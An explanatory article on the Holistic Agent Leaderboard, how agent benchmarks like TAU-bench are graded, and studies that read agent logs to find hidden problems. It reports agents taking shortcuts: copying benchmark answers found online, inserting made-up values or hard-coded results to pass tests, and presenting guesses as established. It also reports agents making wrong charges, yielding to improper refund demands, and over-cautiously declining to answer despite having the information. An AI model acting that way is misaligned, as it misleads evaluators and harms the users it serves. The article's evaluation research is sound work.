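# The claim that agent accuracy scores hide what AI agents actually do

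## What an agent score measures and why HAL was built

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is a public comparison of AI agents, built by a team led from Princeton University. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, posted on 13 October 2025, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues argued that accuracy scores miss much of what agents do. Some agents look up the answer instead of working it out, and some make mistakes that would cost a real customer money. The team found the evidence by using an AI tool to search the logs of the agents' runs, and released the logs to the public.

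An agent here is a language model that works in a loop. It reads an instruction, calls a tool such as a web browser or a command line, reads the result and chooses the next step, until it stops. The prompts, tools and control code around the model are called its scaffold, and the same model can work inside many scaffolds. Researchers compare agents with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for deciding whether an agent did each one correctly. A grader, which is code or sometimes another model, applies the rule, and the accuracy score is the share of tasks it marks as passed.

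### From a conversation to a one or a zero

One of HAL's benchmarks tests airline customer service. It comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which is written as TAU-bench in HAL. The airline part has 50 tasks, a database of invented users, flights and reservations, and a policy document that the agent must follow. A second language model plays the customer.

In the first task, the customer is Mia Li, who wants to fly from New York to Seattle on 20 May, one way, in economy, with three bags and no insurance. She will not leave before 11 a.m. She would like to pay with her two travel certificates, but if the airline accepts only one, she wants to use the larger and put the rest on her card ending in 7447. The agent has none of this information at the start and has to ask for it.

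Yao and colleagues print a run of this task by gpt-4o, a 2024 model. The agent asks for a user ID and calls a tool that fetches the customer's profile, which lists certificates worth $100 and $250 and two credit cards. It searches for direct flights and finds two, at one and six in the morning. The customer only then mentions the 11 o'clock limit. The agent searches again for one-stop routes and offers the two that leave late enough. The customer takes the cheaper one, at $255, and asks to use both certificates. The agent replies that a reservation can take only one, and proposes the $250 certificate plus $5 on the card ending in 7447. The customer agrees, the agent calls the booking tool, and the simulated customer ends the conversation.

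Then the grader runs. The reward for a run is

r = r_action × r_output,

where each factor is 0 or 1. The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the one that the gold answer produces. The gold answer is the correct sequence of actions stored with the task, here a single booking with exactly these flights and payments. The second factor is 1 if the agent's messages contain every fact the task requires, such as a refund amount. Mia Li's task requires no such fact, so the database alone decides, and the run scores 1.

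Nothing else in the conversation affects the score. If the agent had charged the $5 to the customer's other card, one payment entry in the database would have been different and the score would have been 0. An agent that booked the wrong day would also get 0, and so would one that found the two early flights, apologised and gave up, although the customer would regard these three outcomes as different.

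A pass loses information too. An agent could break the airline's policy by making the right booking without asking the customer to confirm it, and still score 1. Yao and colleagues wrote that a reward of 1 may be "necessary but not sufficient" for a successful conversation. They accepted this limitation because comparing two databases is fast and objective, while judging a whole conversation takes people, who are slow and disagree with each other.

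The version of *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) accepted for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference gives a starker example. A web agent that declines to answer a question scores zero, and so does one that leaks the user's credit card details online while trying to answer. For someone deciding whether to let an agent use their accounts, that difference in behavior probably matters more than a few points of accuracy.

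Some zeros have little to do with the agent's ability. Model providers limit how many requests a client can send per minute. Kapoor and colleagues found that if an agent hits that limit and fails without reporting an error, the evaluation records a wrong answer. The scaffold and the grader also affect the score. The HAL team reports on its website, also titled *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on the CORE-Bench Hard benchmark once it ran in a newer scaffold. The automatic grader gave that combination 77.8%, but people who graded the same results by hand gave it 95.5%.

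### The 2024 paper behind HAL

HAL grew out of an earlier criticism of agent benchmarks, *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2024), published in July 2024 by five Princeton researchers who all later co-authored the HAL paper. *AI Agents That Matter* began with cost. A language model gives somewhat different answers each time, so anyone can raise an accuracy score by calling the model repeatedly until an answer works. The paper compared three published coding agents with elaborate designs (LDB, LATS and Reflexion) with very simple alternatives on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. One alternative, called "warming", retried up to five times after a failed test, with the model's randomness turned up a little on each attempt.

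"AI Agents That Matter" reports five runs of every agent. Warming was about as accurate as the best of the elaborate agents. Two of those agents cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. None of the papers that introduced the elaborate agents had reported cost as a headline figure. "AI Agents That Matter" concludes that accuracy alone cannot show progress, because a scientifically empty method such as retrying can raise it, and calls for evaluations that report cost alongside accuracy.

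Kapoor and colleagues also warned that agents can score well by taking shortcuts. The leading agent on WebArena, a benchmark built from copies of real websites, was STeP, which scored 35.8%. Its developers had written policies for the particular tasks in the benchmark. For example, STeP reached a user's profile on the copy of Reddit by adding a fixed ending to the web address, which would stop working if the site changed its addresses. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that this design made sense for STeP's developers, who had set out to solve tasks known in advance. But a company choosing a web agent from the leaderboard would have been misled. They held benchmark developers responsible for preventing shortcuts, because closing a shortcut once is easier than checking every agent for it.

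Their last complaint was that developers ran these tests in different ways. The developers of LATS and STeP had each dropped some tasks from a benchmark and marked some wrong results as right. The order of the tasks affected results on WebArena, because its copy of Reddit limited how often an agent could post. Standard software existed for testing plain language models, but it was not enough for agents, and the paper listed an agent evaluation framework as future work.

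### How HAL works

HAL is the same group's attempt at that framework. In an outside audit, *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) describes it as the infrastructure that answered the 2024 call, but also finds that HAL's cost column counts some model calls twice.

Its core is a harness, the software that runs agents on benchmarks, records what they do and has the results graded. The main design decision was to keep the agent and the benchmark apart. A benchmark supplies the tasks, any files they need and the scoring procedure. An agent only has to offer one Python function, which takes a task as input and returns an answer. The harness handles the traffic between them:

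1. It sets up an environment for the task, which can be the researcher's own machine, a container or a rented virtual machine, and copies in the task files and the agent's code.
2. It starts the agent and records every model call through Weave, a logging tool, with a label that ties the call to its task.
3. It collects the answer, passes it to the benchmark's grader for comparison with the gold answer, and adds up accuracy and token use for the leaderboard.

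Because the two sides connect only through that function, researchers can run a single agent on many benchmarks without rewriting it. They can also run hundreds of tasks at once, each on its own virtual machine. Kapoor and colleagues report that this cut an evaluation from weeks to hours.

The published study covers nine models on nine benchmarks, with 21,730 runs at a reported total cost of about $40,000. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task.

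| Field | Benchmark | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Web | Online Mind2Web | Operate live websites, for instance by setting shop filters |
| Web | AssistantBench | Answer questions that take several steps of browsing |
| Web | GAIA | Combine web search with reasoning |
| Science | CORE-Bench Hard | Reproduce the computations in research papers |
| Science | ScienceAgentBench | Analyse and plot data |
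| Science | SciCode | Program scientific algorithms |
| Coding | SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fix real reported faults in software |
| Coding | USACO | Solve competition programming problems |
| Customer service | TAU-bench Airline | Book, change and cancel flights under a policy |

For most benchmarks, the team used a scaffold that other researchers had designed for that benchmark. It also ran its own general-purpose scaffold on three of these, and compared two specialised scaffolds on Online Mind2Web. The Claude models did better with one of those two and OpenAI's models did better with the other, so which of two models ranks higher can depend on the scaffold.

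Evaluating agents remained difficult even with the harness. When a new version of a model came out, one provider swapped it in the same day under the same name, so results from before and after the switch were not comparable. OpenAI dropped a setting that many scaffolds relied on, which broke those scaffolds on its newer models. "We live in the Windows 95 era of agent evaluation," Kapoor wrote in a September 2025 post, which appears on HAL's *Insights* page.

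The team ran most configurations only once and gave no confidence intervals, because repeating the expensive benchmarks would have cost too much. The 2024 paper had criticized agent evaluations for rarely including error bars. TAU-bench Airline and SWE-bench Verified Mini have only 50 tasks each. If an agent passes 25 of 50, and the tasks are treated as independent, the standard error is about seven percentage points, so a gap of a few points between two agents could easily be due to chance.

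A single attempt per task also gives no idea of how consistent an agent is. Yao and colleagues had proposed a measure for this, pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If the agent makes n attempts at a task and c succeed, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n; averaging over tasks gives the score. An agent that succeeds in six of eight attempts has a pass^1 of 0.75 but a pass^2 of only 15/28, or about 0.54. In their own test on retail tasks, gpt-4o fell from about 61% for one attempt to about 25% for eight in a row. With n = 1, as in most of HAL, only pass^1 is available.

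The models date from 2025 and include GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1. The team added some later models, then paused additions to work on measuring reliability. Liu notes that the code repository was archived in July 2026. The leaderboard shows how agents performed in that period, so it is a poor guide to what they can do now.

### The logs, and a tool for reading them

The logs behind the scores have remained more useful than the scores themselves. The team released the logs of all its runs, which contain 2.5 billion tokens of model calls (a token is a word or a piece of one). Each log is a full record of a run, including the model's instructions and output, the tools it called and what they returned, the settings and the token counts. The log of Mia Li's booking would show whether the agent asked before it charged the card.

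Anyone can download the logs, but they are encrypted to stop automated programs from reading them. These programs constantly copy text from the web, and much of it ends up as training data for new models. If the logs were plain text, benchmark tasks and their answers could end up in that data, and a later model might pass because it had seen the answers. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* website offers a decryption script, which needs one standard Python package and works on a single archive or a whole folder. Liu used that script in 2026 to recompute parts of the leaderboard without running any agent.

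The logs average about 115,000 tokens per run. Much of that is likely repetition, since an agent usually resends the conversation so far with each new call, but 21,730 logs are still far more than a research group can read.

The HAL team therefore used Docent, a tool from Transluce. Transluce is a nonprofit AI research lab that launched in October 2024, according to SCAI's profile of its co-founder and chief executive, *Jacob Steinhardt*. A Docent user writes a description of a behaviour, such as "the agent searches for the benchmark's answers online", which Transluce's *Search and clustering* calls a rubric. Language models then read each log and decide whether it contains the behaviour, and the user can group the matches to see which problems are most common.

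Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts docent* describes how Docent helped find software packages that GPT-4o had tried to use on the InterCode benchmark but that were missing from the test environment. Once the researchers installed them, the model's score rose from 68.6% to 78%. The lower score was partly due to the test environment, a problem visible in the logs but not in the score. Kapoor and colleagues applied Docent to logs from four of their nine benchmarks: AssistantBench, CORE-Bench Hard, SciCode and TAU-bench Airline.

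## What the 2025 log review found and how strong the evidence was

The log review covered about a tenth of HAL's runs. Kapoor and colleagues included all runs of the specialised scaffolds on the four benchmarks, a total of 2,184 logs from 48 pairings of a model with a scaffold. They later dropped the TAU-bench logs from their statistics because the agent in those runs turned out to have a serious flaw, which left 1,634 logs from 36 pairings.

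### From logs to flags

The team removed redundant entries that its logging tool had added, then loaded the cleaned logs into Docent with each run's score. For every benchmark, it wrote simple questions in six categories: instruction violations, tool failures, barriers in the environment, self-correction, verification and cheating. It refined these into rubrics in Docent, usually by writing out a full decision tree in plain language. GPT-5 then marked which rubrics each log matched, and the team compared the matches with the scores and checked a sample by hand.

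The rubrics for the same category can differ between benchmarks. For verification on AssistantBench, GPT-5 had to answer yes "if the agent double-checks key results using an independent second source". On SciCode, an agent counted as verifying its work if it wrote at least one test of its own and passed it. On CORE-Bench, the agent had to produce the required output files before writing its final report. A single figure for "verification" therefore combines quite different behaviors.

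The team also had to decide what counted as success. SciCode agents solved fewer than 10% of the tasks outright, so they counted a run as a success if the agent solved any part of its task. AssistantBench gives partial credit. The cut-off for success there was a score of 0.75 in some comparisons, while any score above zero counted in others.

### What the hand check covered

GPT-5 can misread a log, so the researchers read some of the flagged logs themselves. They report precision, the share of flagged logs that really contain the behaviour:

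precision = correct flags / (correct flags + false flags).

Precision was 0.87 for instruction violations on AssistantBench (49 logs), 0.94 for instruction violations on TAU-bench (36 logs) and 1.00 for verification on CORE-Bench (31 logs). The samples are small, so even 31 correct flags out of 31 are compatible with a true precision of about 91% at the usual 95% confidence level.

These are good results, but they cover only three of the 24 rubrics. None of the three is a cheating rubric, so nobody knows how often GPT-5 wrongly flagged an agent for cheating. Kapoor and colleagues write that they checked a SciCode rubric, but their table lists TAU-bench instead and has no results for SciCode.

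Precision also leaves out the cases that GPT-5 missed. Suppose agents broke an instruction in 174 logs, and GPT-5 flagged 100 logs, 87 of them correctly. Precision would be 0.87, but GPT-5 would have missed half of the violations. To estimate the misses, someone would have to read logs that GPT-5 did not flag. The team reports no such estimate and explains that false alarms are much easier to check than misses when logs are this long and complex.

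For one AssistantBench rubric, the team also compared GPT-5's flags with Claude Sonnet 4's. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.82, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each model had flagged half of the logs, a kappa of 0.82 would mean they agreed on 91% of them. This is some evidence that the flags were accurate, but it is limited because two language models can make the same mistake.

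### Answers found online

In their abstract, Kapoor and colleagues describe agents "searching for the benchmark on HuggingFace instead of solving a task". Hugging Face is a website where researchers share models and datasets, including benchmarks with their answers. The finding is based on eight cases in AssistantBench in which an agent came across the gold answer on Hugging Face or on the preprint server arXiv. HAL ran 33 AssistantBench tasks with 12 model configurations, for a total of 396 runs, so the eight cases are about 2% of runs.

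The appendix describes three examples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the answer to its task in the dataset on Hugging Face and continued without it. In another run, the same model found the answer and remarked that the dataset was for benchmarking AI agents. GPT-4.1 found an answer in an arXiv summary and decided not to use it. In at least two of the three runs, the agent did not use the answer it found, so the run does not count as cheating under the team's own rubric, which applies when "apparent success hinges on leakage" or on a similar trick.

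It is also unclear how many agents went looking for the benchmark. Peter Kirgis, a co-author at Princeton, showed one of the Claude cases in a talk at a forum during the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. According to *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs* (Kirgis, 2025), the dataset appeared in an ordinary web search, and the agent then opened the page and found the answer.

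Even if all eight agents had copied the answer, this would have raised average accuracy across the 12 configurations by at most about two percentage points. The effect on a single model could be larger if it accounted for several of the cases. HAL did not measure how much copying raised accuracy, but such effects can be measured. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a test in which Scale AI also caught models looking up benchmark answers. When Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, performance fell by about 15%.

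### Hard-coded results and guesses

The evidence of shortcuts is stronger on CORE-Bench, where the agent is supposed to run a paper's code and read off the results. After its script failed, DeepSeek V3 edited the file to insert made-up values. One o4-mini agent searched the code for an axis label instead of producing the figure, and another guessed the results from prior knowledge. When GPT-5 could not reproduce a paper's code, it calculated the values from the data by a different method than the one specified. This last case seems milder, since the agent did analyse the data.

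On SciCode, Gemini 2.0 Flash had to compute Chern numbers, a quantity used in physics, but returned a hard-coded matrix of zeros. DeepSeek V3 added a fallback solution with fixed values. Kapoor and colleagues write that agents did such things to pass the benchmark's tests, but the attempts can't have raised these two models' scores much, since with this scaffold DeepSeek V3 solved none of the 65 tasks and Gemini 2.0 Flash solved one. A scientist who received the matrix of zeros would still want to know that the agent hadn't calculated it.

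AssistantBench agents also guessed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to estimate snowfall from ten years of data, but it found data for only some of the years and presented the result as a full estimate. An o4-mini agent could not open a review website and answered from "external knowledge". Kapoor and colleagues state that some agents gained accuracy by guessing, but they don't say how much. The closest figure is for instruction violations, which GPT-5 flagged in 45% of the successful AssistantBench runs. The team's example of a violation is an agent that finds the nearest bar and says it has wheelchair access without checking any source. If the flags are right, many successful runs contained a claim that the agent had not established. However, the rubric as printed describes the opposite of this example, an answer with all the necessary evidence, presumably by mistake.

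Agents could also lose points for being cautious. AssistantBench's instructions are to return a blank answer rather than guess when the agent can't find the information, but the scaffold's instructions are to return an answer and mark the attempt as unsuccessful. Claude Opus 4 tried to abstain in the scaffold's way, by explaining what was missing, and the grader counted its explanation as a wrong answer. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes declined to answer even when it had found the right information, because it wasn't sure it had enough.

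Kapoor and colleagues conclude that "agents often take shortcuts," but they don't give an overall rate. Their tables have figures for the other five categories on AssistantBench, SciCode and CORE-Bench, but no row for cheating. The examples show that shortcuts happened with several models, but not that they were common or changed the leaderboard.

### The test examples inside TAU-bench's own agent

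The review's firmest result concerns TAU-bench, a benchmark that the HAL team then had to remove from its statistics. The official TAU-bench repository includes a few-shot agent, which receives worked examples in its prompt before it starts a task. The team ran this agent with a dozen model configurations, at a cost of about $1,000. The Docent analysis later revealed that the file supplying the examples, and therefore the agent's prompt, contained examples from the test set.

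The team discarded all accuracy results for this agent, and HAL's published TAU-bench scores come only from the general-purpose scaffold. Kapoor and colleagues do not estimate how much the leak raised the scores. They write that without the log analysis, they might have published inflated numbers.

This finding does not depend on GPT-5's error rate, because anyone can compare the example file with the test tasks. The same comparison, made before the first run, would have exposed the leak with little effort. So the case does not quite prove the team's conclusion that automated log analysis is "essential, not optional", a position that *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) later argued for agent benchmarks in general. But the team had used official code in good faith, and the accuracy scores did not reveal the leak. A log contains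 the whole prompt, so anyone reading it could have found the leaked examples.

### Wrong cards and refunds

The payment mistakes come from the same few-shot agent. The appendix lists eight airline conversations with errors that could cost money, and three involve the wrong means of payment. In one, an agent running Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a $1,000 budget. In another, the same model completed a purchase on the wrong credit card and could not reverse it. GPT-5 also charged a booking to the wrong method, and in a different conversation it failed to charge $50 for an extra bag. Gemini 2.0 Flash refunded $200 for a delayed flight when the instructions allowed $100. In the remaining three conversations, the agent booked business class against the customer's wishes or booked the flight home from the wrong city.

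These examples are still useful as evidence even though the agent's scores were withdrawn. The leak made the accuracy figures meaningless because an agent could pass by following a solution it had already seen. But a wrong charge is something the agent did, and access to correct solutions should have made it less likely. The leak could still have caused a wrong charge if the agent copied a detail, such as a payment method, from another customer's example. Kapoor and colleagues don't discuss this possibility. Anyone who uses the logs as evidence also has to check who made each booking, because Liu found archived HAL logs that attribute actions written by the grader to the agent.

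A wrong charge scores zero, as it would have in Mia Li's booking, but the score doesn't show how bad the failure was. Kapoor and colleagues write that agents "often" take actions that would be catastrophic in real use, but again they give examples and no rate, and the customers and their money were simulated.

### Why runs failed

The review does report rates for more ordinary problems. The table gives the share of failed runs, then of successful runs, in which GPT-5 flagged each problem.

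| Benchmark | Instruction violation | Tool failure | Environmental barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 67.0% / 44.7% | 32.1% / 24.5% | 56.4% / 2.3% |
| SciCode | 10.5% / 0% | 97.7% / 100% | 43.8% / 28.0% |
| CORE-Bench | 62.8% / 28.1% | 89.7% / 83.9% | 40.3% / 10.6% |

Instruction violations appear in over 60% of the failed runs on AssistantBench and CORE-Bench. On CORE-Bench these are formatting errors. The agent must write its results to a file with fixed labels and data types, and a typical violation is entering text where the file needs a number. An agent can therefore do the science correctly and still fail, although violations were also flagged in 28% of successful runs, which suggests that they did not always cause failure.

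Tool failures were so common on SciCode and CORE-Bench that they barely distinguished good runs from bad ones. The SciCode rubric flags a run for a single failed tool call, and nearly every agent had at least one.

Environmental barriers are obstacles that the agent could not get past, such as a crashed browser, a search tool that refused further requests or a software package that would not install. Kapoor and colleagues reported them in roughly 40% of failed tasks. They matter for the leaderboard because the model is not at fault. On AssistantBench, they appeared in 56.4% of failed tasks and 2.3% of successful ones. That gap follows almost entirely from the rubric, which counts barriers only in runs that ended without a final answer, and such runs could hardly succeed.

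Better environments would not necessarily turn 40% of failures into passes, because an agent whose browser crashed might still have gone on to give a wrong answer. The team acknowledges this. To find out how many runs would have passed, it would have had to save the state of the agent and its environment at each failure, correct the error and replay the run from there, which it lacked the resources to do.

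### Does checking the work help?

The same difficulty affects the review's most encouraging finding, that agents did better when they verified their work. On SciCode, agents that verified their work succeeded in 50% of runs, compared with 27% for those that didn't. The rates were 77% and 55% on AssistantBench. The gap was much smaller on CORE-Bench, where the rates were 30% and 26.5%. Agents that corrected a mistake midway also succeeded more often. Kapoor and colleagues write that self-correction made success 1.5 to 4 times as likely, but the highest ratio in their table is just under 3.

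These correlations could arise even if verification doesn't help. Agents may have more time to check their work on easy tasks, and stronger models may both check more and solve more. On SciCode, the rubric creates part of the correlation, because an agent counts as having verified only if it passes its own test, and code that passes a test is already more likely to be correct.

The first version of the paper, in which Kapoor and colleagues compared only raw rates, did not adjust for any of this. For the conference version they added a logistic regression, which estimates how each behaviour relates to success when the benchmark, the model, the task and the length of the run are held fixed. In simplified form, with p as the probability of success:

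log(p / (1 − p)) = constant + benchmark + model + task + β₁ × messages + β₂ × barrier + … + β₆ × verification

The odds of success are p / (1 − p). Each behaviour multiplies these odds by its odds ratio, which is e to the power of its β. The odds ratio was 1.87 for verification (95% confidence interval 1.39 to 2.53), 1.58 for self-correction, and 0.31 for an instruction violation.

The regression roughly controls for task difficulty and model strength, but it can't control for luck within a run. For example, a web agent that finds a plausible answer early has steps left to look for a second source, while an agent still stuck on a pop-up has nothing to verify. The heading "Causal inference results" is therefore too strong for these results. The raw comparisons appear a page earlier under the more accurate heading "Correlational results".

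Kirgis told the forum that agents are "nearly twice as likely to succeed" when they are able to verify a solution. If this refers to the odds ratio of 1.87, it confuses odds with probability. Take an agent with a 50% chance of success. Its odds are 0.5 / 0.5 = 1. Multiplied by 1.87 they become 1.87, which corresponds to a probability of

1.87 / (1 + 1.87) ≈ 0.65.

An agent that starts with a 50% chance of success rises to about 65%, which makes success 1.3 times as likely. An agent that starts at 10% rises to about 17%, which is closer to double. The raw ratio of success rates on SciCode also happens to be 1.87, so "nearly twice as likely" is a fair description there, but not for the other two benchmarks, where the ratios are 1.39 and 1.13.

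### More reasoning and less accuracy

In the abstract, Kapoor and colleagues also report "higher reasoning effort reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", a phrase that has been widely repeated. This finding comes from the accuracy scores, not the logs. Many models have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much they work through a problem before they act. The paper compares a lower and a higher setting in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. In the body of the paper, Kapoor and colleagues write that accuracy was equal or lower at the higher setting in 21 of the 36.

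In the paper's leaderboard tables, accuracy with more reasoning fell in 17 of the 36 comparisons, slightly less than half, stayed the same in four and rose in 15. Some of the changes were tiny. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 40.0% to 39.3% on one version of Online Mind2Web, a loss of two tasks out of 300. Others were large in both directions. Claude Opus 4.1 dropped from 54% to 32% on TAU-bench, while o4-mini rose from 31% to 58% on USACO. More reasoning often failed to help, which is useful to know when it costs more, but the results don't support a general claim that it hurts accuracy.

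At least one summary of the paper by Kapoor and colleagues, on a website that summarizes research, left out the qualifications. It said that higher effort "reduced accuracy in 21 of 36" runs and that some agents achieved high scores by searching Hugging Face for the answer key. It also said that agents on web tasks "leaked credit card information", which the paper gives only as a hypothetical example.

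## How the claim became a general case for reading logs

HAL's best-known examples were of agents that seemed to gain points they hadn't earned. Less than two months after the paper appeared, a score on one of the team's own benchmarks turned out to be far too low.

### Correct answers marked wrong

In November 2025, the HAL team tested Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard with CORE-Agent, its standard scaffold for that benchmark. The model scored 42.2%, below the 51.1% scored by its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.1. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher outside the team, then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold. That run produced the two scores mentioned earlier, 77.8% from the automatic grader and 95.5% after manual grading. Kapoor (2025) declared the benchmark solved in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

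About two thirds of the increase came from the scaffold. But Opus 4.1 scored almost nine points lower with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent, and Kapoor was unsure why. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have hindered a stronger model. Either explanation casts doubt on HAL's assumption that one scaffold could serve many models fairly.

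The remaining third came from grading errors. The benchmark's developers had run each paper's code three times and accepted any number inside a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a further run should fall. For three runs the standard formula is

mean ± 4.30 × s × √(1 + 1/3),

where s is the standard deviation of the three results. If the code gives exactly the same number every time, s is zero and the interval shrinks to a single value. An agent whose result differed in the last decimal place then failed. Other questions had more than one reasonable reading, and the grader accepted only one.

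The team accepted Opus 4.5's answers on eight affected tasks and removed a ninth task because its dataset had gone offline. (The reported scores show a gain of seven tasks rather than eight, from 35 of 45, or 77.8%, to 42 of 44, or 95.5%.) When the team built the benchmark, the best agents solved about 20% of it, so few of them reached a correct answer by an unexpected route. Kapoor concluded that many grading errors appear only once agents are good enough to trigger them. This is the only entry on the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard with a manual score, so its 95.5% isn't comparable with the automatic scores below it.

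Graders on other benchmarks also reject good work. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 public runs that graders had marked as failures. The runs came from five benchmarks in which agents operate websites or desktop software. Two language models read every log, including the screenshots. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of the logs, including all those on which the models disagreed.

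The failure mark was wrong in 23 runs, or 15.3% (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 of these the agent had done the task, and in the other seven the task was broken. One required the agent to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. CAPTCHAs and search engines that no longer worked blocked five of the 23 runs examined on AssistantBench, which HAL also uses. The reviewers found no wrong marks in 24 runs on WorkArena, where the grader checks records in a business database.

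These errors change a score less than the headline figure may suggest. If an agent passes 40 of 100 tasks and 10.7% of the 60 failures are grading mistakes, the corrected score is about 46%. Dong and colleagues didn't examine any passes, so they can't say how many points the same graders award by mistake.

### One attempt or five

By early 2026, the HAL team had turned to another weakness of its scores, their reliance on a single attempt. It stopped adding models to the leaderboard to do this work.

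The difference between ability and reliability is clearest in two measures with confusingly similar names. For pass^k, all k attempts have to succeed, while pass@k is the probability that at least one of them does. Take an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, with independent attempts, and let k be 5:

pass^5 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

pass@5 = 1 − 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.9997

A programmer who can test five patches and keep one that works cares about the 99.97% chance that at least one attempt succeeds. An airline has more reason to look at the 33% chance that all five succeed, because it can't issue a refund five times and keep the best one.

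Real attempts at the same task are rarely independent. An agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the others scores 80% on both measures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) captures this difference with a measure of outcome consistency. If p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, the task's consistency is (2p − 1)². A task solved in four of five attempts scores 0.36, and a task solved in all five or none scores 1. Because an agent that always fails gets a perfect score, the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

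The team tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on GAIA and on 26 TAU-bench Airline tasks that an earlier review had judged sound. Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also rephrased instructions, made tools fail, changed data formats and asked the agents how confident they were. They grouped twelve measures under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

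Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on TAU-bench and almost none on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled failing tools well, but many did worse when the same request was reworded. The most common safety violation on TAU-bench was still a wrong charge or refund, although the newest models committed far fewer violations overall.

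The study covers two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and Opus 4.5's jump on CORE-Bench suggests that another scaffold might give a different profile. Much of the study also doesn't require reading logs; pass^5, for example, can be computed from a table of passes and failures. Logs are needed to compare the actions an agent took on different attempts, and for the safety measures, where a language model searched the conversations for violations.

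### Three inferences from a score

In May 2026, Kirgis and colleagues turned these separate problems into a general argument in a position paper. They have some stake in it, because they include people from Transluce, Apollo Research and Meridian Labs, which all make tools for analysing logs. They argue that anyone who relies on a benchmark score to deploy an agent makes three inferences, and that a pass or a fail can't confirm any of them.

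An agent's score is not a reliable measure of its capability when a shortcut raises the score or a faulty test lowers it. In one cybersecurity benchmark, agents found the answers in online write-ups. On HCAST, a benchmark from the evaluation group METR, a scoring bug led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance.

An agent with real capability may still be of little use. METR researchers found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the SWE-bench solutions that passed the tests, often because of poor code quality. A capable agent may also be unsafe to deploy, because it can reach the right result through a harmful step, such as bypassing a security policy.

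Kirgis and colleagues give four principles for finding such problems in logs:

1. Decide what the analysis is for, since this sets the standard of proof. A search for deleted databases needs only a few confirmed cases but should miss as few as possible. A study of how a behaviour relates to success has to keep both misses and false alarms low.
2. Check that the logs are complete enough for the question. Nobody can judge whether an agent cheated without the instructions it received.
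3. Write a rubric and compare its labels with human labels, preferably on logs that played no part in writing it.
4. Relate the labels to the results. If nearly all the cheating happened in failed runs, it can't have raised the score much. Claims about causes need an experiment or something close to one.

HAL's 2025 review, by some of the same people, would not have met all of these, because it included no estimate of how many cases it missed.

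### Half the tasks in TAU-bench Airline

To demonstrate the method, Kirgis and colleagues returned to TAU-bench Airline with 13 models, a simple tool-calling scaffold and the HAL harness. They first looked for tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time, and for tasks that stronger models failed more often than weaker ones. Both patterns suggest something is wrong with the task. The researchers then used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Docent to review logs, along with the policy and the gold answer, and assess whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. They then checked every task themselves.

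They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the gold answer broke the airline's policy, for instance by cancelling a booking that the agent was not allowed to cancel. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer. The other eight had database or grading errors, such as a flight with one date in the reservation and another in the database.

Without these tasks, average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, a gain of 19 percentage points. The paper's statement that the benchmark understated performance by "nearly 50%" refers to the relative difference, since the original figure is 48% lower than the corrected one.

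The doubling is weaker evidence than it looks, because dropping 25 tasks that agents almost never pass five times in a row would double the score even if those tasks were merely hard. The two halves of the benchmark are the same size, so for the overall average to be 20.8%, average pass^5 on the discarded tasks must have been about 1.6%. The correction is justified only if those tasks are faulty. There is good evidence that they are, because a group at Amazon had separately flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which are also on the list by Kirgis and colleagues, who discovered the Amazon work only after finishing their own.

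They then used the logs to study how agents handle a pushy customer. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer presses for something the policy forbids. A language model searched these conversations for cases in which the agent gave in and granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in, which would matter to an airline choosing between them. The comparison rests on only 13 tasks, and Kirgis and colleagues don't report how often the language model misjudged whether an agent had given in.

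### Checking the automated reader

That omission matters because the approach depends on automated readers. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, explain how to test them in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*. Kapoor is a co-author. They use "scanner" to mean any automated method of finding patterns in logs, from a keyword search to a language model with a rubric.

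After running the scanner, the researcher draws a sample that covers passed and failed runs, every category in the rubric, and the cases where the scanner's result was uncertain. The sample must include logs that the scanner did not flag. People then label the sample, ideally without seeing the scanner's results. If the behaviour is a matter of judgement, several people label it. Comparing their labels with the scanner's results gives its precision and its recall, the share of real cases that it flagged.

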